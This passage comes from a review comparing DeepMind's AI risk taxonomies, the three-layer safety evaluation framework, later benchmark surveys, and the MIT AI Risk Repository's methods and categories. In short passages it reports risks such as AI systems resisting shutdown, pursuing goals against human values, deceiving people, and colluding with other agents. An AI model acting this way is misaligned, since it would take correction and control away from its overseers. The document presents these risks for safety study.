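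Unequal access is less clear. Neither version includes measurements of who can use language models. According to the 2022 entry, a virtual assistant that needs broadband may be out of reach for poorer or more remote populations, and richer groups would then gain most. That is a forecast, so "anticipated" is the better label. However, the overview table cites work on unequal benefits in a column headed as evidence of risks in large language models. The same column lists sources for two other risks described in the text as anticipated, the exploitation of users' trust and threats to cyber security.

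Other labels that stayed the same do not fit the new definition well. Stereotypes spread through an assistant's supposed identity remain "observed", although the main evidence comes from five South Korean voice assistants and from AI systems that do not use language. Malicious code remains "anticipated", although its entry refers to an experiment in which GPT-2 wrote false reports of cyber threats. According to the 2021 report, professional security analysts believed them. If a convincing fake blog post is enough to make disinformation an observed risk, these reports should count as well. They show deception rather than malware, but the paper discusses them under malicious code.

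The evidence for exclusionary norms is also more directly about language models in the 2022 paper, but it is not much stronger. The 2021 examples included software that cropped photographs to emphasise women's bodies, and face recognition that assumed everyone was a man or a woman. The 2022 entry relies on a finding that GPT-3 often answered "America" when the correct answer was a rarer name, such as that of a town in Namibia. This shows a preference for common words, but it is much less certain that it shows the exclusion of people.

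### Method and presentation

In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues described collecting risks from publications and then adding others from their own experience. The 2022 paper instead describes starting with "horizon-scanning workshops" among DeepMind researchers, then using a literature review to deepen the analysis and check for gaps. Horizon scanning is an organised search for early signs of future developments, and the paper cites a review of its methods by Philip Hines and colleagues (2019).

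This sounds more systematic, but the paper does not give the number of workshops, their dates, or any rules for accepting or rejecting a proposed risk. Every heading in the 2022 paper has a source in the 2021 list, so if the workshops took place between the two versions, they added no new categories. If they took place earlier, the 2022 paper describes the original work more fully. Either way, the participants all worked with one laboratory, and outsiders still cannot repeat the exercise.

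The 2022 paper changes the presentation of the risks more than the list itself. It drops the invented exchanges between user and model, and gives each observed risk one paragraph of evidence and another on remedies. For false information, Weidinger and colleagues describe models that look up facts in a separate body of text, and WebGPT, which searches the web and cites what it finds. They also suggest that a model could return a blank response to questions in sensitive fields such as medicine. A laboratory can act on the 2022 version more easily than on the longer 2021 discussion.

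The 2022 paper leaves out two chatbots that provided some of the 2021 report's best evidence of actual harm. Lee Luda gave out people's addresses and bank details, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, denied the Holocaust on Twitter before the company withdrew it. The 2022 paper's evidence on privacy and hate speech consists almost entirely of researchers' tests.

Anticipated risks received much less space, and usually no discussion of remedies. The entry on surveillance shrank to three sentences. The 2021 report explained that a model can learn to recognise a type of text from a few examples, so a government could use one to find its critics among millions of messages. The 2022 paper says only that models could make surveillance cheaper and more effective. This cut weakens the entry more than losing an anecdote would, because when a risk has not yet occurred, the explanation of how it might occur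 is most of the case for taking it seriously.

The 2022 paper also omits the section that traced risks to their points of origin. Its overview still names a mechanism for each area, but it no longer separates, for example, a problem in the training data from a problem in the training method. The 2021 report stressed that a remedy further downstream might be easier to apply. The 2022 paper added that some risks, including those from harmful training text, may be easier to deal with during early research and training than in a finished product. The two statements are compatible, since the best place to act depends on the risk, but the 2022 paper makes a stronger case for acting early.

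By contrast, the change from "fair enough" to "safe enough" in a section title only brings the title into line with what the 2021 section already argued. That section, on how well a model must perform before anyone uses it, already used "safe enough" in its text and argued for stricter standards where more is at stake. Weidinger and colleagues also shortened the section. They replaced questions about how to settle disagreements over offensive speech and how often to update a standard with a short remark about who sets the thresholds, which contains the 2022 paper's only citation of the 2021 report.

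The 2022 discussion also argues more clearly that testing how a human-like chatbot affects people requires studying the user and the model together. The 2021 report had called for more research of this kind, and the 2023 framework made the idea central.

### Scope and longer-term risks

The "Limitations" section of the 2021 report became "Scope" in the 2022 paper. Both versions cover only the operation of models and exclude systems that combine language with images or robotics. The 2022 paper drops the earlier insistence on separate assessments for such systems and says only that several of its insights also apply to them.

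The new statement also corrects the earlier inconsistency over chatbots. It excludes particular applications, such as chatbots for psychotherapy, but makes an exception for general-purpose chatbots.

The discussion of longer-term risks changed in both wording and references. For risks that depended on capabilities several years away, Weidinger and colleagues had originally cited Stuart Armstrong and colleagues on controlling an AI that only answers questions, and Zac Kenton and colleagues on language agents. For superintelligence, they had cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that name.

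In 2022 the authors say they focus on risks in the most advanced current models. They refer readers elsewhere for the safety of superintelligence and of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most tasks. They still cite Bostrom and Kenton, but replace Armstrong's work with a 2018 survey of safety research by Tom Everitt and colleagues. They also acknowledge that many of their risks "intersect with longer-term concerns". The 2021 statement drew a firmer boundary, although the report sometimes crossed it, for instance by linking users' false beliefs to AI safety.

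The change of scope has little practical effect, since it added no new risks. The focus on current models is also somewhat at odds with a list in which half the headings are for risks that nobody had yet observed in one. The focus is probably meant to include harms that current models could plausibly cause, but the military-strategy example, which the paper explicitly places in the future, goes beyond even that.

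The 2022 paper also omits the 2021 report's warning that a full ethical evaluation would have to weigh benefits against risks, and its section calling for research on benefits. The 2021 report did not attempt such an evaluation either, so the 2022 analysis is no narrower, but its readers are less likely to notice that the evaluation is missing.

### Reasons the texts do not give

The passage on autonomous weapons could have been cut because of a length limit, a reviewer's objection or a change of mind, but the published paper does not show why. The 2022 acknowledgements thank one more commenter than the 2021 ones, but they do not record what anyone suggested.

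New evidence probably does not explain the new label for disinformation, because few of the sources were new. The authors may have adopted a different standard or decided that the first label was a mistake. The shorter entries on surveillance and fraud don't show that they had become less worried about those risks, because they shortened almost everything. Earlier drafts, reviewers' comments or the authors' own accounts would be better evidence of their reasons than a comparison of the two texts.

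## The 2023 framework: a survey of safety evaluations

By October 2023, a partly new group of DeepMind researchers, again led by Weidinger, thought the risks of generative AI had been identified well enough to start measuring them. They use *evaluation* to mean measuring an AI system's performance or effects and then judging the result against a standard such as "safe enough". They propose a framework for such evaluations, revise the six risk areas, and survey the evaluations that researchers had already applied to generative AI.

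Measuring a harm is harder than naming it. Testers can't observe stereotyping directly, so they have to measure something else in its place, and they may choose badly. One test of stereotypes in language models used associations between pairs of words, but some pairs, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", were harmless, so a model could do badly on the test without stereotyping anyone in a harmful way.

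### Three layers of evaluation

The framework sorts evaluations into three layers according to what the tester examines:

- **Capability** covers the AI system and its technical parts, such as outputs, training data and filters. The usual methods are benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a score), ratings by human annotators, and adversarial testing, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful output.
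- **Human interaction** covers the people who use the system or see what it produces. Researchers run psychological experiments and user studies, or monitor how people use a released product.
- **Systemic impact** covers society, the economy and the natural environment. The methods are pilot projects, impact assessments, forecasts and simulations.

Each layer covers more context than the one before. For example, a benchmark may show that a model can give instructions for making a dangerous compound. An experiment with users could measure whether someone relying on the model in a laboratory would follow those instructions without realising the danger, or how easily a malicious person could obtain them. At the systemic layer, researchers could model how a biological hazard made with the information might reach the public.

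Different teams can work on all the layers at once rather than in sequence. The boundaries between layers are also gradual. Adversarial testing normally measures capability, but if the testers record how difficult they found the attack, they also learn something about human interaction.

The framework goes beyond the first layer because safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole, a lesson taken from safety engineering. Checking parts one at a time developed in industries that handled hazardous materials under tightly controlled conditions. It suits software badly because people can use software in so many ways. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) applies the same lesson to tests of AI ethics. In a talk summarised by the National Academies, Weidinger cited aerospace as a field where the broader approach had succeeded.

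Weidinger and colleagues also suggest who should do each kind of evaluation. They make model developers mainly responsible for testing capability, and companies that build products mainly responsible for testing human interaction. They say governments and other outsiders are often best placed to study systemic impact. This division makes sense in terms of expertise, but outsiders may lack the data. For example, a public agency can't calculate a model's carbon emissions if the developer won't disclose how much computing power it used.

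### Misinformation at each layer

The 2023 paper examines misinformation in detail. The most obvious capability test measures factual accuracy. The TruthfulQA benchmark measures how often a model repeats falsehoods learned from human writing, and other tools compare a model's statements with Wikipedia or a database of facts. These tests take few resources, so developers can repeat them throughout training. But they can quickly go out of date when knowledge is changing, as it was during the Covid-19 pandemic.

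An inaccurate output doesn't always mislead people. Few would believe a video of a cat scuba diving, but a genuine photograph can mislead if somebody attaches a false claim to it. Weidinger and colleagues therefore suggest testing how credible an output looks and whether it concerns something politically sensitive, such as an election. Credibility is hard to test automatically. Software can score how closely generated images resemble real ones, but critics say these scores poorly match human judgements of quality.

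At the human interaction layer, researchers can test whether an output deceives people by asking participants to tell real content from synthetic content, or measure whether AI-written propaganda changes their opinions. They may also find that a remedy has side effects. In earlier research, labelling some content as fake made people more inclined to believe unlabelled content, which psychologists call the *implied truth effect*. Testing an image generator alone would not reveal whether labels on AI-generated images have the same effect.

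The systemic layer concerns changes across a population, such as falling trust in the news or a growing share of false synthetic content in what people read. To estimate ChatGPT's effect on what people contribute to the open web, one study cited in the paper compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between places with different levels of access to the chatbot. The paper also puts tests of *watermarks*, hidden signals that identify AI-generated content, at this layer. That is a doubtful choice, because a test of whether a watermark survives cropping examines only the technology.

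An incident from May 2023 shows why evaluations at different layers can produce different results. An AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter, several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. A capability test could have shown that an image generator could produce a convincing explosion, and an experiment could have shown that people believed it. Neither would have covered the news reporting and trading that led from the fake image to a financial loss.

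### Six revised harm areas

Weidinger and colleagues needed categories for sorting existing tests, so they merged earlier taxonomies of risks from text, audio and image generators. They said they did not regard the resulting taxonomy as a new contribution. They don't explain how it differs from the 2022 list, so readers can only infer the reasons for each change.

| 2022 area | 2023 area | Entries in 2023 | Main changes |
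|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion | Representation & Toxicity Harms | Unfair representation; unfair capability distribution; toxic content | Exclusionary norms have no separate entry; toxic content includes gore and child sexual abuse material |
| Information Hazards | Information & Safety Harms | Privacy infringement; dissemination of dangerous information | Personal data and other dangerous information are separate again |
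| Misinformation Harms | Misinformation Harms | Propagating false beliefs; erosion of trust in public information; pollution of the information ecosystem | Material harm has no separate entry; two effects on society do |
| Malicious Uses | Malicious Use | Influence operations; fraud; defamation; security threats | Defamation is new; weapon development returns; surveillance and censorship have no entry |
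| Human-Computer Interaction Harms | Human Autonomy & Integrity Harms | Violation of personal integrity; persuasion and manipulation; overreliance; misappropriation and exploitation | Harms from lack of consent join harms from conversation |
| Environmental and Socioeconomic harms | Socioeconomic & Environmental Harms | Unfair distribution of benefits; environmental damage; inequality and precarity; undermining creative economies; exploitative data sourcing and annotation | Exploitative data sourcing and annotation is new |

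The 2023 framework broadened "Information Hazards". In 2022 the DeepMind researchers had merged personal data with other sensitive information. The 2023 list separates them by likely damage, with one entry for privacy and another for threats to security. It also covers dangerous information that a model *generates*, such as instructions for a new biological hazard, whereas the earlier entries had concentrated on information that a model leaked or inferred. A developer can try to keep secrets out of the training text, but that won't be enough if the model can combine harmless facts into something dangerous.

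The 2023 framework renames "Human-Computer Interaction Harms" and also changes what the category covers. It keeps overreliance and manipulation but drops the entry on stereotypes spread through an assistant's supposed gender or ethnicity, although "unfair representation" could cover them. The entry on using a chatbot to extract private information is also gone, except for a phrase about exploiting trust in the manipulation entry. The new entries include deepfakes made without the subject's consent and models trained on artists' work without permission. The old title would not have fitted these two harms, because neither requires the victim to have any contact with the AI system.

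One likely reason for the new title is that human interaction had become a layer of evaluation. Any kind of harm can arise when people use a system, so an area defined by conversation would have overlapped with the others. Another likely reason is that the framework added image and audio generators, whose harms often fall on people other than the user. The text is consistent with both explanations.

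The misinformation area shifted towards harms to society as a whole. Two of its three entries, lost trust and polluted sources of information, describe effects that researchers can measure only across a population. The 2022 heading on material harm, for example to someone who follows bad medical advice, has no direct successor. The paper still mentions medicine and law in its discussion of misinformation, but its list doesn't mention them.

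Exploitative labour in building AI systems has its own entry for the first time, with the exposure of annotators to toxic material as the example. The entry on environmental damage covers development as well as use, but the earlier documents had already discussed the energy and emissions of training. The entries on malicious use omit surveillance, which is puzzling because both earlier documents had an entry for it and nothing about image or audio generators makes it less likely.

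The 2023 table also replaces the labels "observed" and "anticipated", which applied to risks, with similar labels for examples. Thirteen of the 21 entries have at least one example marked as real, and the other eight have only hypothetical ones. These marks need checking, because one "real" example, a synthetic video of a nuclear explosion that caused mass panic, cites a news story about a fake photograph of the Pentagon.

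### From text to images, audio and video

The 2023 framework covers media other than text without adding a new top-level risk area. In 2021 the DeepMind researchers had excluded systems that combine text with images, saying they needed separate assessment. In 2023 Weidinger and colleagues kept one list for all media but still called for separate tests, because the same risk can take a different form in each medium.

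Sometimes words, images or sounds are harmful only in combination. The caption "these smell bad" is harmless beside a picture of a skunk but may be harassment beside a picture of a group of people. Ordinary footage of a military exercise becomes misinformation if it is given a soundtrack describing an invasion. A tool that checked only the words or only the pictures could miss the harm in both examples.

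Images also require choices that text can avoid. A model writing about a wedding can leave the culture unstated or mention several, but a picture of a wedding has to show particular clothes and a particular setting. In audio, a transcript of a synthetic voice loses sarcasm and tone, and it can't show that the voice belongs to a real person who never agreed to its use.

### How the researchers found and counted evaluations

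For the 2023 survey, the co-authors and reviewers gathered every evaluation they knew of up to 10 October 2023. An evaluation (for example, a dataset with a metric, or a user study) qualified if somebody had already applied it to a generative AI system. The researchers then coded each one by harm area, layer and type of output.

A year later, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) reported a more systematic search in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*. They searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the websites of AI policy organisations for the names of risks combined with the names of well-known models and terms such as "audit" and "social impact". They also read developers' technical documents, followed citations and invited submissions through a public form. They found more than 200 evaluations. The two teams were largely the same people, so the second survey isn't an independent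 check of the first.

| | Weidinger and colleagues | Rauh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to 10 October 2023 | 1 January 2018 to 15 December 2023 |
| Main source | Evaluations known to co-authors and reviewers | Systematic searches and public submissions |
| Evaluations of representation harms | 83 | 95, including toxicity |
| Share of these on gender and occupation | 17% | 23% |
| Evaluations of audio output | 4 | 4 |
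| Evaluations of video output | 0 | 0 |
| Areas with especially low coverage | Information and safety; autonomy and integrity; socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use; autonomy and integrity; socioeconomic and environmental |

In the first survey, three-quarters of all evaluations tested text. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reports that 85.6% of evaluations tested the capability layer, 9.1% the human interaction layer and 5.3% the systemic impact layer.

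Both teams infer three gaps from their counts. Several risks have few tests or none (the coverage gap), few tests examine people or society (the context gap), and few apply to anything but text (the multimodal gap). The 2023 paper's summary swaps the explanations of the last two, so the one headed "context" is about text and images. The discussion that follows makes the intended meaning clear.

### Do the counts support the three gaps?

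The multimodal gap has the strongest support. Systems that produced convincing speech and music already existed, so a lack of systems to test can't explain the shortage of audio tests. The absence of video tests is weaker evidence. Video generators were at an earlier stage, and the surveys excluded existing datasets on harmful video because nobody had yet applied them to generative AI.

The context gap is probably real too, though the percentages may exaggerate it. The first survey depended on what its contributors knew, and people who work at an AI laboratory are likely to know more benchmarks than field studies. An economist who studies how chatbots affect wages may also not call the work a safety evaluation. Rauh and colleagues searched more broadly for such studies and still found few, which reduces this worry.

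The low number in 2023 was also partly to be expected, however responsible the developers were, because ChatGPT was less than a year old when the first survey closed, and social effects take time to appear and longer to study. A count also doesn't show how many tests of each kind would be enough. It gives a benchmark that a program runs in minutes the same weight as a long study of hospital staff, even though the study may be more informative.

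The coverage gap is the hardest to judge. Weidinger and colleagues say that a large number of tests does not prove good coverage, though a complete absence is a clear warning. Between the first survey and the second, they dropped information and safety harms from the areas they singled out as poorly covered and added malicious use. Two months of new publications are unlikely to explain that change. Differences in searching and coding seem more plausible, so the ranking of areas deserves less confidence than the finding of a general shortage.

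The evidence that tests of representation are too narrow is also mixed. Only 17% of the tests covered gender and occupation, so most measured something else. Sixty of the 83 (72%) covered only text, slightly below the share for all evaluations. The gaps in the tests are better evidence. The researchers found several discrimination benchmarks that considered only two genders or skin colour, and they found little on age, disability, religion or class.

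They also explain how one narrow measure spread. Two datasets, Winogender and WinoBias, originally tested whether software could work out whom a pronoun refers to. Because the datasets link occupations with gender, researchers reused them to measure social bias in text generators. OpenAI borrowed the idea in its document on DALL-E 2, an image generator, and later tests of images measured bias the same way. At each step, it was easier to reuse an accepted test than to ask what else bias might include.

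However thorough its search, a survey that sorts tests into a taxonomy can find gaps only in the categories the taxonomy contains. The 2023 list has no entry for surveillance or censorship, so the survey could not show whether anyone tests for them. The same is true of ordinary malfunction, which the earlier lists had also left out.

### Can anyone test systemic effects before release?

Weidinger and colleagues largely accept one possible objection to the third layer, that nobody can observe how an AI system changes society until people use it. They write that people can foresee societal harms and act to prevent them before release, but can measure them only afterwards. They also admit that evidence from a finished rollout comes too late to guide the design. This is a version of the *Collingridge dilemma*, in which a technology is easy to change while its effects are still hard to predict,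 but hard to change by the time they are clear.

According to the 2023 paper, partial evidence is available before a system is widely released. Researchers can study comparable technologies, forecast effects, or watch a pilot in one hospital or business. Economists, for example, have compared what AI models can do with the tasks that make up particular jobs.

The paper describes weaknesses in these methods. A forecast of which jobs are exposed to AI doesn't show whether the workers will become more productive or lose their jobs. A pilot may show an effect that disappears once every competitor adopts the same tool. A pilot would also be a poor way to study public trust in the news, since a few hundred users can't change what a whole country believes.

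The paper therefore combines early tests with monitoring after release, and says that organisations must be ready to delay, change or suspend a system. Monitoring and being ready to respond are the stronger part of the reply, because they don't depend on correctly predicting a system's effects on society. But a company can change or suspend a system only while the system is under its control. If it has published the model's parameters, other people can keep running their own copies.

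### Dangerous capabilities, social impact and AI assistants

Other researchers drew the boundaries differently in proposals published the same year. In May 2023 Toby Shevlane and colleagues, several of them from DeepMind, addressed extreme risks, such as those from strong skills in cyberattack or manipulation. Their abstract distinguishes *dangerous capability evaluations*, which measure what harm a model could do, from *alignment evaluations*, which measure how inclined it is to use its abilities for harm (reposted on a forum in Stein-Perlman 2023, *DeepMind: Model evaluation for extreme risks*).

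In terms of the three layers, both mainly test the model. This makes them practical, because a developer can run them before release and act on the result. But when announcing the proposal, Google DeepMind acknowledged that such tests could miss some risks that depend too heavily on social, political and economic forces outside the model.

The two approaches are fairly compatible. Weidinger and colleagues cite Shevlane's work on security threats and argue that their layers can serve both researchers who worry about discrimination and those who worry about extreme risks. Testing whether a model can write an effective cyberattack belongs to the first layer, and testing whether an ordinary criminal could use the model to carry one out belongs to the second.

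The June 2023 proposal from Irene Solaiman and colleagues concentrates on social impact. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as having two levels. The base level contains seven subjects that researchers can study without knowing how people will use a system: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content. The other level concerns people and society, including trust, inequality and the concentration of authority.

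This arrangement covers the cost of building a system alongside its behaviour, and includes a category for financial cost that DeepMind's list lacks. It also combines much of what DeepMind divides between human interaction and systemic impact. DeepMind's division is more useful for choosing a research method, since an experiment with 50 users has little in common with a study of national employment. Solaiman's base level is easier to turn into a checklist for developers.

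Reuel and colleagues did turn it into one. They preferred it to the 2023 DeepMind framework, which they thought focused too narrowly on model behaviour. That description is hard to reconcile with the DeepMind paper, which mainly argues that testing model behaviour is not enough and includes exploited annotators and carbon emissions in its list of harms. Solaiman was also one of Reuel's co-authors, which may have made her scheme the natural choice.

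DeepMind followed with a long report on AI assistants, published in April 2024 by Iason Gabriel and many colleagues. It covers assistants that plan and carry out a series of actions for a user, whereas the earlier taxonomies mostly considered systems that answer questions or produce content. The report discusses the technology first, then the relationship between assistant and user, and then society, roughly following the order of the three layers. It gives far more room to subjects that had been single entries in the earlier lists, such as manipulation, misplaced trust and human-like design. It also raises questions that hardly arise with a single chatbot, such as how assistants acting for different people should cooperate.

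### Have the gaps closed?

Two later surveys help to answer this, although neither repeats DeepMind's count. Reuel and colleagues deliberately leave out effects on people and society, and *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews only benchmarks. These surveys therefore can't show whether developers now run more tests of human interaction or systemic impact, but their results give little sign of a general improvement.

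Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. They scored how much detail each gave on the seven base-level subjects, from 0 for nothing to 3 for a full account. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations 2.64. Part of that difference is probably because the outside studies were included for evaluating one of the seven subjects, whereas a developer's report counted even if it mentioned none. Still, few developers reached the top score on any subject. Google had the highest average in a sample of 16 organisations, at 1.30.

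Reporting on environmental impact became worse. The study's four models from the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25, and its eleven from the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. Developers had published environmental figures before, so technical difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Reporting on bias also became less detailed over the period, though not steadily, and improved in the last quarter. Only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned the labour behind data and content moderation, a harm that DeepMind had added to its list in 2023.

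These scores measure what companies publish, and a company may run tests that it keeps private. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said companies left out environmental figures because they didn't want to look bad. Another said evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Outsiders can test a model for bias themselves, but they need the developer's records to study its energy use or the pay of its annotators.

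The second survey suggests that even capability testing, the best-covered layer, has serious weaknesses. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 tested only known risks, with triggers fixed in advance. Two looked for unforeseen failures. This coverage gap differs from the one DeepMind reported, because a developer could have a benchmark for every entry in a taxonomy and still miss failures that nobody had thought to include.

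Most of these benchmarks, 166 in all, also relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished minor harms from severe ones, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. Under pass/fail scoring, a model that produces one mild insult could receive the same score as a model that explains how to make a weapon.

Yu and colleagues also combined benchmark failure rates with estimates of how often the relevant situations arise in real use. They showed that conditions outside the test could make systems with similar scores differ about tenfold in the risk they would pose after release.

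## The AI Risk Repository: a systematic review of published classifications

By 2024, researchers had published so many classifications of AI risk that the classifications needed a review. Slattery and colleagues carried out a *meta-review*, a review of other reviews and classifications. Their search was systematic, so another team could repeat it, unlike DeepMind's 2021 reading of the literature.

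### Protocol, search and exclusions

Slattery and colleagues registered a protocol in April 2024 on the Open Science Framework, a public site where researchers record their plans. Registration makes it harder to adjust the rules to suit the results. They disclose that they later added two exclusions, one for work on a single category of risk and one for work on the sources of risk or the process of assessing it.

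On 4 April 2024 they searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and seven servers that host preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. A record had to contain at least one term from each of three groups:

- "artificial intelligence", "AI", "artificial general intelligence" or "AGI";
- "framework", "review" or a word beginning with "taxonom";
- "risk", "harm" or "hazard".

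This search would miss a document that used only the term "typology" or "classification". The team therefore also checked the references of the included documents, looked for later papers citing them, and asked their authors and other experts what the search had missed.

The first version drew on 17,288 records. The team read 91 documents in full and included 43. The database search, the most systematic part of the review, found 21 of those, slightly less than half. Another 13 came from references and citations, and nine came from experts. Some of these other 22 were reports from companies and advocacy groups, which academic databases seldom hold. The search also missed Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of ways an AI could become dangerous, which later became the starting point for one of the Repository's two classifications.

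Slattery and colleagues excluded book chapters, theses, editorials and commentaries because trial searches suggested they would add a lot of screening but few relevant results. They also excluded work on a single location, industry or product, such as the image generator DALL-E, and work that only discussed somebody else's classification. They advise readers with a narrow interest, such as medical diagnostics, to use taxonomies made for that field.

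The AI Risk Repository includes only documents in English because its creators lacked the resources to find and translate others. In the current version, 55 of the 74 documents have a corresponding author in the United States, the United Kingdom, China or Germany, and none has one in Africa. The Repository therefore can't show whether people elsewhere worry about different risks.

The rules also left room for judgement. The collection includes an article on harm to animals and a report on interactions between AI systems, each classified under only one of the Repository's 24 subdomains. It also includes a test report on a credit-risk model, in which the team found no risk it could classify.

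### Screening with a learning program

Two of the authors screened the titles and abstracts. They practised on 23 randomly chosen articles and agreed on 21. Then they used ASReview, a program that learns from reviewers' decisions and shows them the records most likely to be relevant first. This saves a great deal of reading because reviewers can stop before the end, but they may miss relevant records if they stop too early.

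They worked in four steps:

1. They labelled a random sample of 264 records to give the program examples of relevant and irrelevant work.
2. They read from the front of the queue, using a simple model that relied on the words in each record. They planned to stop once they had found every paper on a short list of key papers, had screened at least twice the estimated number of relevant records, had screened more than 10% of the total, and had found nothing relevant in the last 50.
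3. They switched to a neural network that compares texts by meaning, and continued until they had again read 50 records without finding anything relevant.
4. They searched the rejected records for mistakes with a newly trained model, and stopped after another 50 without a find.

The second step has four stopping conditions, intended to keep screening going until it has found 95% of the relevant records in the queue. The team met three of them, but one of the key papers was still several thousand places back, which the team attributes to a bug. After the switch in step three, the paper appeared within the first two records.

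That recovery is reassuring, but four key papers are a small test. If the first model badly misplaced one paper the team knew about, it may have misplaced others they didn't know about, which the second model also had to catch. DeepMind's 2022 paper was one of the four, so the team knew of it before they began, and finding it shows only that the search worked.

One reviewer then read the 91 full texts. A second reviewer checked only 10% of them, about nine documents, and the two agreed on every one.

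### What counts as one risk

Five of the authors copied the risks into a spreadsheet, recording the name, description and page number of each category and subcategory. They kept the original wording and tried not to interpret it. Readers can therefore trace any entry to its source and disagree with how the team classified it.

As with DeepMind's list, though, the number of entries depends on how finely each document divides its subject. The nine documents added in April 2025 brought about 600 new entries, and the nine added that December brought about 200. The number also depends on how much detail the team keeps when copying. One document added in December 2024, a comparison of government regulations and company policies, has more than 300 categories. Yet all 13 documents in that update added only about 300 entries, so the team must have recorded at least some of the documents in less detail.

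The sources are also less systematic than the review. Of the 74 documents, 32 don't explain their method in any detail and only 12 define risk. Another 20 are narrative reviews, which summarise existing literature without a fixed search procedure. A risk that appears in an early paper and again in several such reviews gets a new entry each time, even without new evidence for it.

### From 43 documents to 74

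| Version | Released | Documents | Risks | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 777 | 23 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 56 | Over 1,000 | 23 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | 24 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 | 24 |

Slattery and colleagues described the fourth version in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version had about 770 risks, and the three updates added about 300, 600 and 200. These figures add up to about 1,870, which is 145 more than the published total. Rounding might explain part of the difference, and so might entries that the team later removed.

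Unlike the first version, the later versions grew only through recommendations from experts, authors or members of the public, which supplied all 31 documents added since August 2024. Of the 74 documents now included, 40 come from recommendations and 21 from the database search of April 2024. Slattery and colleagues received 44 recommendations between May 2024 and March 2025 and accepted 22. From then until December 2025 they received 78 and accepted nine. They apply the same inclusion rules to recommended documents, but which documents are recommended depends on who has heard of the project.

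The MIT AI Risk Initiative said in *Repository Updates* (2024) that it intended to update the Repository every quarter of 2025. It released two updates that year, and the 2026 paper describes two review cycles a year. In August 2026 the Initiative's index of resources still listed the December 2025 version as the newest. Its *About Us* page mentioned no later version in November 2026 and still gave the third version's rounded totals of more than 1,600 risks from more than 65 sources. It is therefore worth checking which version a figure from the project belongs to. Slattery and colleagues have promised to say on the website if updates to the Repository stop.

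### Seven domains and 24 subdomains

The table gives the final categories, which the team adapted from DeepMind's six areas, and the figures published in March 2026. The "share of risks" is based on the 1,506 entries (87% of the total) that the team assigned to a domain.

| Domain | Subdomain | Share of documents | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% |
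| | 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | 33% | 8% |
| | 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | 16% | 1% |
| 2. Privacy and security | 2.1 Leaking or inferring sensitive information | 56% | 5% |
| | 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 34% | 7% |
| 3. Misinformation | 3.1 False or misleading information | 37% | 3% |
| | 3.2 Polluted information and loss of shared reality | 16% | 1% |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% | 6% |
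| | 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 5% |
| | 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 37% | 5% |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | 33% | 4% |
| | 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | 34% | 3% |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 6.1 Centralised power and unfair distribution of benefits | 41% | 4% |
| | 6.2 Inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 4% |
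| | 6.3 Devaluation of human effort | 32% | 2% |
| | 6.4 Competitive dynamics | 21% | 1% |
| | 6.5 Governance failure | 27% | 4% |
| | 6.6 Environmental harm | 38% | 4% |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 49% | 7% |
| | 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 26% | 5% |
| | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 8% |
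| | 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | 30% | 3% |
| | 7.5 AI welfare and rights | 3% | Under 1% |
| | 7.6 Multi-agent risks | 7% | 3% |

The seventh domain, which has no counterpart among DeepMind's six areas, contains 26% of the risks and appears in 78% of the documents. Both figures are the highest for any domain.

Subdomain 7.1 covers what an AI system does when its goals conflict with people's, such as resisting shutdown. Subdomain 7.2 covers abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as deception or breaking into computer networks, whether a criminal, a government or the system itself used them. Subdomain 7.3 includes ordinary failures, such as a model that works in testing but breaks down in conditions its training didn't cover.

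Multi-agent risks come from interactions between AI systems and can arise even if each system is safe alone. The systems may compete harmfully, collude against people's interests, or fail to coordinate despite sharing a goal. Slattery and colleagues illustrate the last problem with research on driving models. Some models had learned American conventions for giving way to emergency vehicles, and others had learned Indian ones. They shared the goal of clearing a path, but together they blocked traffic in 77.5% of the scenarios.

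Subdomain 7.5 covers what people would owe to AI systems that could feel pleasure or pain. It is unusual because the possible victim is the AI system.

A fixed list of categories also loses some distinctions. The article on harm to animals separates deliberate harms from accidental ones, and divides the deliberate harms into those society accepts and those it condemns. The Repository puts all of the article's risks under "environmental harm", alongside data centres' electricity use.

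The paper and the project's website number two subdomains differently. In the paper, 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* reverses them, so it is safer to cite a subdomain by name than by number.

### Entity, intent and timing

The Repository's second classification describes how each risk comes about. It has three parts:

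- *Entity* identifies whose decision or action leads to the risk. In the March 2026 figures this is an AI system for 42% of risks, a human for 38%, and something else or unclear for 20%.
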